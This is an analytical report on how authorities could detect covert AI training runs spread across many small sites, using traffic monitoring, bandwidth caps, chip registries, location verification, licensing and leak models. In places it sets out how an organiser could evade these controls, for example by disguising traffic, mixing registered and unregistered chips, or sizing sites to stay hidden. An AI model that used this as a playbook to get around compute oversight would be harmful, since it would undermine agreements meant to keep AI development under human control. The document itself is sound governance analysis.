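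Traffic volume might help reveal a covert run. Rahman estimates that a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP needs less than 40 Mbit/s per site, which is below the average US upload speed of 57 Mbit/s. The cheapest version of that run may need somewhat more, because sending its 34-gigabit compressed update every nine and a half minutes averages 60 Mbit/s, or 30 Mbit/s if the chips use 16-bit arithmetic and take twice as long for each step. Average Chinese connections are slower, at 47 Mbit/s up and 207 Mbit/s down, but in Rahman's simulator, using them only increases the number of sites from 34 to 38 and the cost from $31 million to $34 million.

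Household connections can reach these speeds, but few households use that much for long, whereas a training site would exchange data day and night for two years. At 40 Mbit/s, it would move 432 gigabytes a day, or about 13 terabytes a month, which few homes come near. Some businesses do, because they host websites, back up files or store video around the clock, so an authority that looked only at volume would mostly find those businesses.

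### Where Rahman and Seferis and Fist differ

Seferis and Fist, writing about chips rented from cloud providers, argue that a training run should normally exchange no data with the outside world, so a provider can be suspicious of any workload that looks like training and also sends data out. They add that a split run sends out updates at regular intervals, in a recognisable pattern, and that each part of a split frontier run would itself be a very large job.

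Rahman assumes the sites are unknown and use ordinary internet connections, and rates monitoring by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness against both private groups and governments. Rahman rates the burden on everyone else as medium and doesn't recommend the measure, but calls for more research while thinking that evaders have the advantage.

Both could be right about their own case. A cloud provider sees the chips as well as the traffic, and it has a limited number of large customers. If one of Rahman's sites were in a cloud data centre, 432 gigabytes a day leaving a training job would stand out. An internet provider would see the same traffic without knowing whether it came from an AI chip.

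The number of connections makes this much worse. Suppose a test for training traffic caught every covert site and wrongly flagged only one connection in 10,000. Among 100 million connections, it would produce 34 real leads and 10,000 false ones. Seferis and Fist expect investigations of only a few companies, but an authority following up these leads would have to visit thousands of homes and businesses that own no AI chips.

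Even in the cloud, it is becoming less safe to assume that a training run exchanges no data with anything outside its cluster. Google and others now openly train across several data centres, so a large, regular exchange between two clusters does not necessarily mean that anyone is evading a rule. A provider would have to ask the customer what the exchange was for.

Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal which workloads belong together, but that this will be difficult unless cloud providers share information. Both they and Rahman think that an organiser could probably disguise the traffic.

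*Beyond Training* (2026), which draws on Ansari's review, goes further and describes each site's computing and bandwidth in such a run as indistinguishable from non-AI work. This claim is too strong if the observer can take readings from the chips, since Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to recognise undisguised training almost perfectly. It may be nearly true for an observer who sees only the internet connection.

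Traffic records should be more useful once an authority has found one site by other means. Investigators could then ask the internet provider which addresses the site regularly exchanged data with, and any of those might be another site or a server that connects the sites. That search is far smaller than checking every connection in a country, though disguised traffic could still defeat it.

### An experiment on recognising training from traffic

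*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the network traffic from different kinds of AI work on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a 100 Gbit/s link. The tests included training two language models in the ordinary way, training one of them again with DiLoCo, and running models that answer questions or generate images and video.

| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
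|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, almost continuously |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | Nothing most of the time, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 gigabytes per second |
| Answering questions | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Bursts of up to 700 kilobytes per second |

DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of traffic were still easy to tell from ordinary use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested triggering an alarm when traffic reaches one megabyte per second, or two gigabytes in an hour.

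These alarm levels work between servers in an AI data centre because the legitimate traffic there is so small, and they would be useless on the open internet. One of Rahman's covert sites, exchanging 40 Mbit/s, would move five megabytes per second, five times the first level, and would reach the second in under seven minutes. But a household watching a film in 4K also exceeds the first level of one megabyte per second.

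The experiment was also small and used only a basic form of DiLoCo on an 8-billion-parameter model. It is decent evidence that infrequent exchange alone does not hide training between two monitored servers. It provides much less evidence about compressed updates, which can be over a hundred times smaller, or about large commercial clusters, whose everyday traffic may be heavier. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their work a starting point.

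### Capping everyone's bandwidth

If an authority can't recognise training traffic, it could try to make connections too slow for training. In Rahman's simulator, slowing connections from 100 to 10 Mbit/s raises the hardware cost of a run of 10²⁵ local-equivalent FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion, because the run then needs thousands of sites.

That jump may be too steep. On a 10 Mbit/s connection, the 34-gigabit update takes nearly an hour to send, so the sites would have to train for about 100 to 200 steps between exchanges. In the original DiLoCo experiments, even longer intervals did little harm, and roughly a fifth more computation would make up for it. Those experiments used small models with few replicas, and the harm could be greater with 34 replicas. Still, a fifth more computation is far from a ninetyfold increase in cost, and Rahman acknowledges that DiLoCo remains workable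 at lower speeds. Better compression would weaken a cap further, because an update a tenth the size would take as long to send at 10 Mbit/s as today's does at 100.

A milder cap of 30 Mbit/s would do less, because the simulated run would then cost $119 million, which a large company could afford. Even that cap would cut the average American upload speed by almost half. A cap of 10 Mbit/s would cut upload speed by more than four-fifths and download speed by 97%.

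Rahman calls a general cap politically unpalatable and rates its burden on society "extreme", the worst rating for any countermeasure in the study. A cap would also be hard to enforce, because the organiser could buy a faster connection wherever one is on sale, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. If hospitals, film studios and other businesses that need fast links were exempt, the organiser could apply for an exemption too.

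Rahman nevertheless gives a cap a high rating against private groups, since few could pay for thousands of sites, and a low rating against governments. A government hiding its own training could exempt its sites, because it controls the regulator and often has influence over the network companies.

### Limits inside declared facilities

A much stricter network limit is possible where inspectors already know about the chips. Under an agreement that bans large training runs, a country might claim that a declared data centre only answers users' questions. Other countries would want proof, preferably without reading the operator's code or its customers' data.

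*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, proposes that the operator divide the chips into *pods*, groups with fast links inside and very slow links to everything outside. The operator could do this by unplugging or downgrading cables, or by installing a switch with a fast and a slow setting. Inspectors and cameras would check the equipment.

The limit depends on how much more data training needs than answering questions. Scher and Thiergart worked this out for pods of 128 H100s and a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

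1. In ordinary training, each pod sends its full gradient at every step. At 16 bits per number, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.
2. When the pod answers questions, it takes in at most about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits each, that is 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less.
3. A cheater might use low-communication training. If the updates were 100 times smaller and went out 100 times less often, the pod would need 13.1 megabytes per second.
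4. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mbit/s) leaves enough room for the questions and slows the cheater's training about a hundredfold.

At 1 Mbit/s, even the 34-gigabit update from Rahman's scenario would take nine and a half hours to send. The 10,000-fold reduction in traffic that Scher and Thiergart allowed for in step 3 still looks reasonable two years later, since Covenant-72B cut its traffic by a factor of about 4,400. They recommend revising the limit as methods improve.

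Under the same limit, loading the full model onto a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need a brief period of fast access, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for dispersed training.

Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, has proposed a looser version in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each pod would have 72 GB200 chips and could exchange up to 1 Gbit/s with the outside. A router would also assign each user's request to a random pod, which would make it hard for pods to pass partly finished work to one another.

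| Proposal | Pod | Limit on outside traffic | Claimed effect on a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 128 H100s | 1 Mbit/s | Training a model of 405 billion parameters takes about 100 times longer |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | One server | 8 Mbit/s | Banned runs can't finish in a reasonable time |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 1,000 Mbit/s | Training a model of 60 trillion parameters takes at least 350 times as much chip time |

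Lucid's limit is a thousand times looser than Scher and Thiergart's because it aims only to prevent models about ten times larger than today's largest. Such a model would not fit in a pod, so pods would have to exchange data constantly. But a pod with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory could hold a smaller model, of roughly a trillion parameters, during training, by the ratio in Rahman's simulator, and 1 Gbit/s is the speed at which dispersal costs least in Rahman's table. For models of that size, the random router would have to provide most of the protection. The estimate of 350 deserves little weight because it comes from an AI-generated analysis, and Lucid has not yet built or attacked the system.

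All three designs restrict traffic between pods but not training inside one. This gap matters most under the strictest rules. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for MIRI's cluster threshold, 128 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so a single pod could break the MIRI draft's limit without sending anything out. The limits also allow work that needs little communication, such as generating reinforcement learning attempts or synthetic data, because it looks like answering questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the main weaknesses. In their prototype, the operator runs the measuring software on its own machines and could falsify the results, so a real agreement would need hardware that both sides trusted.

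A stricter alternative is to record the traffic itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes placing sealed taps on the links between servers to log random samples of the data. Inspectors could later check the samples against what the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture everything entering or leaving a data centre with 100,000 or more chips. Taps could catch training that stays under a bandwidth limit, but they expose far more sensitive information, and encryption between the chips could make the samples unreadable.

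These limits don't work for a room with 16 undeclared chips, because they depend on inspectors who know about the building, cameras in it and approved equipment on the cables. They help against dispersed training indirectly, by making it harder for a government to use its declared data centres as hidden parts of a secret run, so it would have to find other chips.

### Chips that exchange data quickly only within a fixed set

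A manufacturer could build the limit into the chip so that it applies wherever the chip goes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an arrangement known as a *fixed set*, in which chips communicate at full speed with a pre-authorised group and far more slowly with all others. The right speed for communication outside the group is an open question, and a low one could slow legitimate work.

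A fixed set would seriously obstruct conventional training, which needs thousands of chips on fast links. Rahman also expects it to block the exchanges that DiLoCo depends on, but it would do so only if connections outside the set were very slow. A covert organiser already uses small groups of chips with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups, which is the arrangement a fixed set enforces. If the chips could still exchange 100 Mbit/s with outsiders, Rahman's 34-site run would go ahead unchanged. To stop it, the limit would have to be closer to Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mbit/s and cover every route by which data can leave the chip, including through its host computer.

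*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that bandwidth limits in general would probably bring modest benefits in the near term, and that these may shrink rapidly as dispersed training becomes more efficient. It recommends using fixed sets only alongside rules that track total computation.

Existing chips are the larger gap. Rahman notes that current hardware has no fixed-set mechanism and that one can be added only to chips that already have suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The chips in Rahman's cheapest covert runs, H100s and GH200s, are already on the market in large numbers. Building limits into new chips would not affect these, and an organiser could keep using them until they wore out.

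## Counting all the chips, wherever they are

An authority that can't recognise small sites by their heat, electricity use or internet traffic can still look for missing chips. Splitting chips among many rooms makes each room harder to find but doesn't reduce the number of chips. Dispersal also wastes computation, so the organiser needs more chips than they would with a single cluster. By Rahman's figures, a covert run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 544 chips instead of about 200, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 75,000 instead of 2,000.

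Outside analysts can find and measure chips in one large building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 105,000. The covert run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need nearly three-quarters of Horinger's capacity, spread over 4,706 rooms that a satellite analyst would probably never notice. In a complete count of the world's chips, the same number would be missing whether the organiser used one building or thousands.

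Such a count, called chip accounting, can't show where the missing chips are or what they are being used for. They could be training a secret model, or they could be in a smuggler's warehouse or a scrapyard. But a shortfall gives the authority a reason to search and an estimate of how many chips to look for.

### The chip balance and its errors

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up every AI chip that factories have made.
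2. Subtract the chips that inspectors have located.
3. Subtract the chips that officials have certified as destroyed.
4. Treat whatever remains as missing.

missing = made − located − destroyed

Each figure on the right has an error, and these errors combine. If they are independent, the standard error of the result (σ, the typical size of its mistake) is:

σ(missing) = √(σ(made)² + σ(located)² + σ(destroyed)²)

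Even if nobody is cheating, the result will rarely be exactly zero, so the authority has to decide how large a shortage justifies an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest counts and the errors follow a bell curve, it can catch a real shortage 95% of the time only if the shortage is at least 3.3 times σ.

Subtracting one large number from another makes small percentage errors matter a great deal. Suppose there are 40 million chips, and the authority's figures for chips made and chips located each have an error of 0.1%, or 40,000 chips, while its figure for destroyed chips has an error of 5,000. The combined error is about 57,000 chips, so the smallest shortage the authority could reliably detect is about 187,000 chips, two and a half times what the covert run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

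### How many chips exist

By late 2025, all AI chips sold had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number of physical chips at about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, which usually makes little difference.

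Total capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, it would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The table compares the chips needed for Rahman's covert runs with both totals. The last column gives the largest standard error at which the authority could still reliably detect the shortage.

| Covert run (FLOP) | Capacity needed (H100-equivalents) | Share of 15 million (late 2025) | Share of 40 million (end of 2026) | Largest error allowed |
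|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 0.0002% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 544 | 0.004% | 0.001% | 165 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 1,616 | 0.01% | 0.004% | 490 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 9,850 | 0.07% | 0.02% | 3,000 |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 46,080 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 14,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 75,296 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 23,000 |

To detect the largest run, the authority would have to count the world's chips to within about one in 1,750. It would need to count to within four in a million to detect the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and to within ten chips to detect the run that breaks the MIRI draft's limit. A balance of totals might be accurate enough to detect the largest run if manufacturers and owners opened their records, but probably not the other two.

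The task gets harder as the stock grows, because a covert run of a given size uses a smaller share of the chips. The dates of the figures matter too. Growth from 15 to 40 million H100-equivalents in a year means that manufacturers ship nearly 70,000 a day. If the production figures are one day more recent than the location figures, almost enough chips for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP will appear to be missing.

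### How accurate public estimates are

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which it calculates by dividing revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company's shipments outside China had reached 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

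The two totals differ by only about 2%, but a Blackwell chip is much faster than a Hopper. If each Blackwell equals 2.3 H100s, the model's total is about 760,000 H100-equivalents below Nvidia's. That gap is ten times the capacity needed for the largest covert run, though part of it may come from rounding in Huang's numbers.

Huang actually spoke of 6 million Blackwell chips, because each package contains two pieces of silicon and he counted them separately. An agreement would have to say whether "chip" means the package or the piece of silicon, or its count could be off by a factor of two.

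These errors come from working with public information. Nvidia and its suppliers know how many chips they made, and an authority with access to their records would not have to infer the number from revenue.

### Production records and serial numbers

Recording new chips should be fairly easy because so few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and according to Epoch AI, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in those chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts chip sales into the memory, packaging capacity and silicon wafers needed to make the chips. An authority could use the same method to check a manufacturer's declaration. If memory makers have delivered far more memory than the declared chips contain, someone has stockpiled the excess or built undeclared chips.

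Huawei's chips are the main exception. They come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI bases its figures for them on other analysts' estimates. Since a secret Chinese project could use these chips, an agreement between the United States and China would probably need inspectors or trusted monitoring equipment in the factories that make them.

Serial numbers can improve the count further. In a chip registry, the manufacturer records each chip by serial number when it leaves the factory, and owners must report when they acquire, transfer or scrap it. Rahman traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for catching chip smugglers. With a registry, the authority knows which chips are missing and their last known owners, not just how many are missing. It can also account for a chip in transit, because the seller and the buyer both report the transfer.

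Inspectors can test the registry by choosing chips at random and asking to see them. If a share f of the entries is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, inspectors need about 3/f random checks, where f is the fraction of entries that are false. In a registry of 40 million chips, counting each as one H100-equivalent, they would need about 1,600 checks if 75,000 entries were false and about 220,000 if 544 were. If they suspect that all the false entries are in one country, they can check only its chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If that means about 4 million chips, they would need about 160 and 22,000 checks.

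Random checks are therefore a practical way to catch a large diversion that a balance of totals could easily miss. They work only if inspectors can see the chosen chips before the owner can bring any back from somewhere else. They also can't find unregistered chips.

### Chips sold before the count began

Many existing chips would be hard to register. When the registry opens, the authority has to ask owners what they have, and it may have no record showing that an owner left some out.

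Manufacturers' sales records would help, but they often would not identify the final owner. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, or to large cloud companies, which put them into servers. Complete servers made up only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to a 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI. The authority would have to combine Nvidia's records with those of server makers and resellers in many countries, and some of these companies may have closed or may have a reason to lie.

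Smuggled chips are the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. The gap between the low and high estimates is 17 times the capacity needed for the covert 10²⁶ FLOP run. Epoch AI notes that its estimate is somewhat higher than those of the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk, although the ranges overlap.

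Trade statistics can reveal such a gap. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s at about $35,000 each, a typical price for a chip in a server. The comparison suggests that chips have gone missing and gives a rough number, but it doesn't identify who has them. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, traced diverted chips through government records. It considers its count almost certainly too low because it covered only six months and included only chips that the documents named.

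An owner who registered smuggled chips would be admitting to a crime, so many would stay silent unless the agreement offered an amnesty. The gain in accuracy could justify the amnesty, because investigators would no longer have to distinguish the declared chips from those in a covert training run.

Lawful small holdings are another gap. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from registration, so inspectors would not count their chips as located. If these clusters held 1% of the world's stock, they would contain 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the capacity of the largest covert run. Chip accounting therefore requires the owners of small clusters to register too. They could report serial numbers once a year, without moving their chips or accepting monitoring.

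Discarded chips cause a similar error. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them from its totals because it thinks they make little difference. That is reasonable for measuring the size of the industry, but an error of 1% would be too large for a chip balance. Nobody certified the destruction of those chips, so some would stay on the missing list permanently.

### How many chips outsiders can locate

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that by July 2026 Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large data centres, including some under construction, with about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September, after expanding its research, Epoch AI covered an estimated 44% at 86 sites. The rapid increase suggests that analysts could find many more large data centres with more searching. But those 86 sites average well over 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and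 the remaining 56% of capacity must include many smaller sites that are harder to find.

A chip's owner is easier to identify than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so an authority could learn where most of that capacity is by getting accurate declarations from these five companies. The other 29% was about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, which is 58 times the capacity the 10²⁶ FLOP run needs and about 8,000 times what the 10²⁵ FLOP run needs.

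Once inspectors have located a data centre, analysts can estimate its capacity from the building's size and power supply, but they can't count its chips exactly from outside. An error of 5% at Colossus 2 would amount to 75,000 H100-equivalents, and an operator could disperse that many chips without changing the estimate. To get an exact count, the authority would need to check serial numbers inside the building.

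### Chips that report their location

If chips could prove where they are, the authority would not have to send someone to check each one. *Delay-based location verification* relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
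3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds must come from a chip within 150 × t kilometres.
5. Several servers repeat the test, and the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is. The owner can make it seem closer only by extracting its key and answering from another machine.

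Rahman writes that location verification on a high enough share of chips "would preclude distributed training", because the authority could track down the sites. That claim is too strong for a method based on delay alone. A reply after four milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 600 kilometres. That can reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there, but it can't distinguish a declared data centre from a rented office in the same city. If the authority put a server inside each declared facility, a reply within a tenth of a millisecond would place the chip within 15 kilometres of it, though the chip would have to sign the number almost instantly.

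Chips that stop replying are also a clue. Rahman expects that an authority would notice if a large number stopped, which seems right if the change were sudden. Noticing 544 missing chips among 40 million would be much harder. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3.1 405B, 40 million chips would have about 800 hardware failures an hour. Operators would soon repair many of these, but the authority would need a way to follow up on chips that never came back.

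### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip that stops reporting its location can still train a model. With *offline licensing*, the chip needs a digital licence that expires, and it stops working or slows down unless the owner gets a new one. "Offline" means the chip can check the licence itself, without a constant internet connection.

Ansari reviews several designs, including one by Petrie in which the manufacturer puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip. Each block checks the licence and keeps a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Disabling the system would require defeating many blocks, but the blocks are physically exposed across the chip.

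Another design puts the checks in one extra processor, which sits inside a sealed case and monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. The case is easier to protect, but breaking into it defeats the whole system, and nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip. The cheapest approach would add licence limits to the performance counters that H100s already have. Ansari considers this approach the weakest because manufacturers designed those counters to find faults and firmware can access them.

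Licences would make hidden chips much less useful. If an owner hid 16 licensed chips and did not renew, the chips would stop working when the licence expired. If licences lasted only a few months, that would be well before the end of a 740-day run. If the owner did renew, the authority would have another record of who held the chips. Licensing would burden many more lawful owners, however, because small clusters would no longer be exempt from all contact with the authority, as they are under the MIRI draft.

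Whoever issues the licences can switch off other people's computers. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other do this to its chips, and Ansari lists sovereignty among the main threats to this kind of governance. If each government issued licences for its own territory, it could license its own covert sites. Rahman gives a registry combined with location verification a high rating against private groups but only a medium one against governments.

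### Where these methods stand in law and in products

In April 2026, Ansari judged that on-chip metering still required research and development, and cited a review that found no working prototypes. If chip companies began work in December 2026, the development and deployment times Ansari cites imply wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the technology need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find.

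US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold. International proposals that combine licensing, registries and limits on computation were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

Scher and colleagues would at first rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, then replace some inspections as secure monitoring features became available. This would work at declared facilities but not hidden ones.

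### Why chips already sold stay outside

Rahman wrote in 2026 that current hardware had neither location verification nor offline licensing, and that manufacturers could not add them to chips that lacked suitable firmware. Even if every chip made from 2027 onward had both, about 40 million H100-equivalents without them would already be in use. Continued growth would make these older chips a small share of the total but would not reduce their number, and a covert run needs very few of them. The 75,296 H100s in Rahman's largest run are less than 2% of the 4 million Hopper chips that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China.

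Old chips eventually wear out or become uncompetitive. Epoch AI puts their typical working life at three to six years, and found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. But the 3.9-year figure reflects today's rapid progress, which an agreement would try to slow. At the much slower pace Rahman assumed under the MIRI draft, a chip from 2025 would stay useful for much longer, probably until it broke. A stricter agreement would therefore extend how long unregistered chips mattered.

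Starting a registry early would help more than perfecting it. Ansari warns that these controls depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated in a few companies, and that this may change before the controls are developed. A simple list of serial numbers and buyers needs no new hardware. Each month without one adds about two million H100-equivalents to the chips an authority would later have to trace.

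### Combining old and new chips

Rahman points out that newer training methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo allow a single run to use different kinds of hardware, so an organiser could start with new chips that appear in the registry and add older ones that don't. The registered chips could sit in small, lawful clusters with plausible owners, and the authority's count would miss only the older ones. If half the capacity of the 10²⁵ FLOP run came from registered chips, the shortfall would drop from 544 H100-equivalents to 272.

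Older chips make the run less efficient. Rahman recommends a memory limit, which MIRI added to its original draft in 2026. Under that limit, an unregistered site can hold only 16 of the 80-gigabyte A100s. Without 8-bit arithmetic, those 16 train at about a sixth of the speed of 16 H100s. Replacing all 34 sites in Rahman's run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 200 sites of A100s, even before the additional losses from averaging more replicas. Older chips are also among the hardest to trace. Epoch AI's sales data for Nvidia begin in 2022, two years after the first A100s shipped, and Epoch's totals leave out gaming cards, which some AI developers use.

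## People, purchases and leaks across many sites

Unregistered chips still need rooms, electricity and people to maintain them. An authority that can't find the chips may be able to find the organisation that runs them, because that organisation grows with the number of sites.

### What the organiser has to run

Every site needs premises, a power supply, cooling and an internet connection. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts continuously, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling, so many small offices would need an electrician before the chips could go in. The organiser also has to buy and install the hardware, pay the bills, and send someone when a machine breaks. A central team prepares the text, writes the software and watches the training. Covenant-72B's organisers had to change the training settings twice to keep the model learning, and a much larger run would probably need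 at least as much attention.

Repair is the part with the best data. The table applies Meta's failure rate for Llama 3.1 405B, one per 50,000 chip-hours, to three of Rahman's simulated runs, each lasting 740 days. The other inputs are round guesses:

- Each failure takes one visit, and a technician also checks every site once every three months.
- A technician makes one visit per working day and works 220 days a year.
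- Installing a site takes one person ten days, and the organiser wants every site running within three months.
- One office worker handles the leases, bills and purchases for 50 sites.
- The central training team has 20 people, whatever the size of the run.

| | 34 sites | 625 sites | 4,706 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 544 | 31,250 | 75,296 |
| Hardware failures | 190 | 11,100 | 26,700 |
| Visits | 470 | 16,100 | 64,400 |
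| Technicians during the run | 1 | 36 | 144 |
| Installers at the start | 6 | 104 | 784 |
| Office workers | 1 | 13 | 94 |
| Everyone involved (technicians are former installers) | 27 | 137 | 898 |

The totals depend heavily on how fast the organiser wants to start. Taking a year to install the largest network would cut the number of installers to about 214 and the total number of people involved to about 330, but many sites would miss months of training. The number of visits could be lower, because restarting a machine remotely clears some failures. It could also be higher for the 625-site run, which uses older A100s.

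Keeping all 900 people quiet would be harder than paying them. At $100,000 a year each, their wages would total about $180 million over the whole run, less than 5% of the $3.8 billion the hardware costs.

MIRI argued in April 2026 that no organiser could guarantee this, because a dispersed run would need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one. Even the largest run in Rahman's paper, published a month later, has only 4,706 sites. The run that breaks MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has two sites, which a couple of people could look after.

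### A simple leak model

Let q be the chance that a particular site is exposed in a given year, whether through a worker, a landlord, a neighbour or an accident. If the sites are independent of one another, the chance that N sites all stay hidden for T years is:

P(hidden) = (1 − q)^(N × T)

The table uses T = 2. The value of 1% for q is only an illustration.

| Sites | Chance of staying hidden if q is 1% | Value of q that gives even odds |
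|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 16% |
| 34 | 50% | 1% |
| 625 | 0.0003% | 0.06% |
| 4,706 | practically zero | 0.007% |

If the model is roughly right, a dispersed training run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B is very hard to hide, but one that breaks the strictest threshold is easy to hide.

The model also suggests that training faster doesn't help keep the project hidden. The number of sites (N) and the duration in years (T) affect the result only through their product, the number of site-years. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 sites over two years, or 68 site-years, but reaching it in six months would take about 250 sites, or 125 site-years. If each site has a 1% chance per year (q) of exposing the project, the two-year run has a 50% chance of staying hidden and the six-month run has a 28% chance.

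### Where the assumptions fail

The sites would not really be independent, because they would share an organiser, and an organiser who is careless at one site is probably careless at all of them. Tiny probabilities in a model like this usually come from treating a guess as a known quantity. If the authority instead thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance that 34 sites stay hidden rises to 60%, and for 625 sites it rises from about 1 in 290,000 to 1 in 7.

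Sites can also share a supplier, a funder or a member of the training team who leaks information. If these shared links add a 10% yearly chance of exposure regardless of the number of sites, the two-site run's chance of staying hidden falls from 96% to 78%. This matters most for small runs, which are almost certain to stay hidden under the basic model.

Many of the people involved would have little to reveal. An electrician who wires a room for two servers has seen nothing unusual or illegal, but a technician who looks after 30 identical rooms has seen much more. The organiser could give each technician fewer sites, but would then need more technicians.

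Even when someone reports a site, the authority may not find the others. If only one exposure in ten leads to the whole network, the effective q is 0.1%, and the chance of staying hidden rises to 93% for 34 sites and 29% for 625. It remains below 0.01% for 4,706 sites. But the one-in-ten figure would probably rise as the authority found more sites. With q at 1%, it would find about 12 of the 625 sites in two years, or 94 of the 4,706, and it would start to see a pattern after a dozen similar rooms.

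Secrecy also only has to last until the model is finished. An authority that uncovers the network in the third year can punish the organiser, but the organiser may already have copied the model elsewhere.

### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model that counts people instead of sites. It was meant to show that large alleged conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have come to light by now. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a year, the chance L that it comes out within t years is:

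L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three real cases, assuming that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), exposed by Edward Snowden | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
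| Flawed forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Applied to the staffing estimates above, the model gives these chances of exposure within two years:

| Run | People | With Grimes's lowest p | With Grimes's highest p | Site model with q at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 sites | 27 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 50% |
| 625 sites | 137 | 0.1% | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 4,706 sites | 898 | 0.7% | 33% | over 99.9% |

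The two approaches give very different results. For 4,706 sites, a q of 1% means 47 exposures a year, or one a year for every 19 staff. That is more than 200 times the highest leak rate Grimes derived, so insiders alone are unlikely to produce a q of 1%. Most of the exposures would have to come from landlords, neighbours, delivery firms, fire inspectors or burglars, or from an authority actively looking for the sites.

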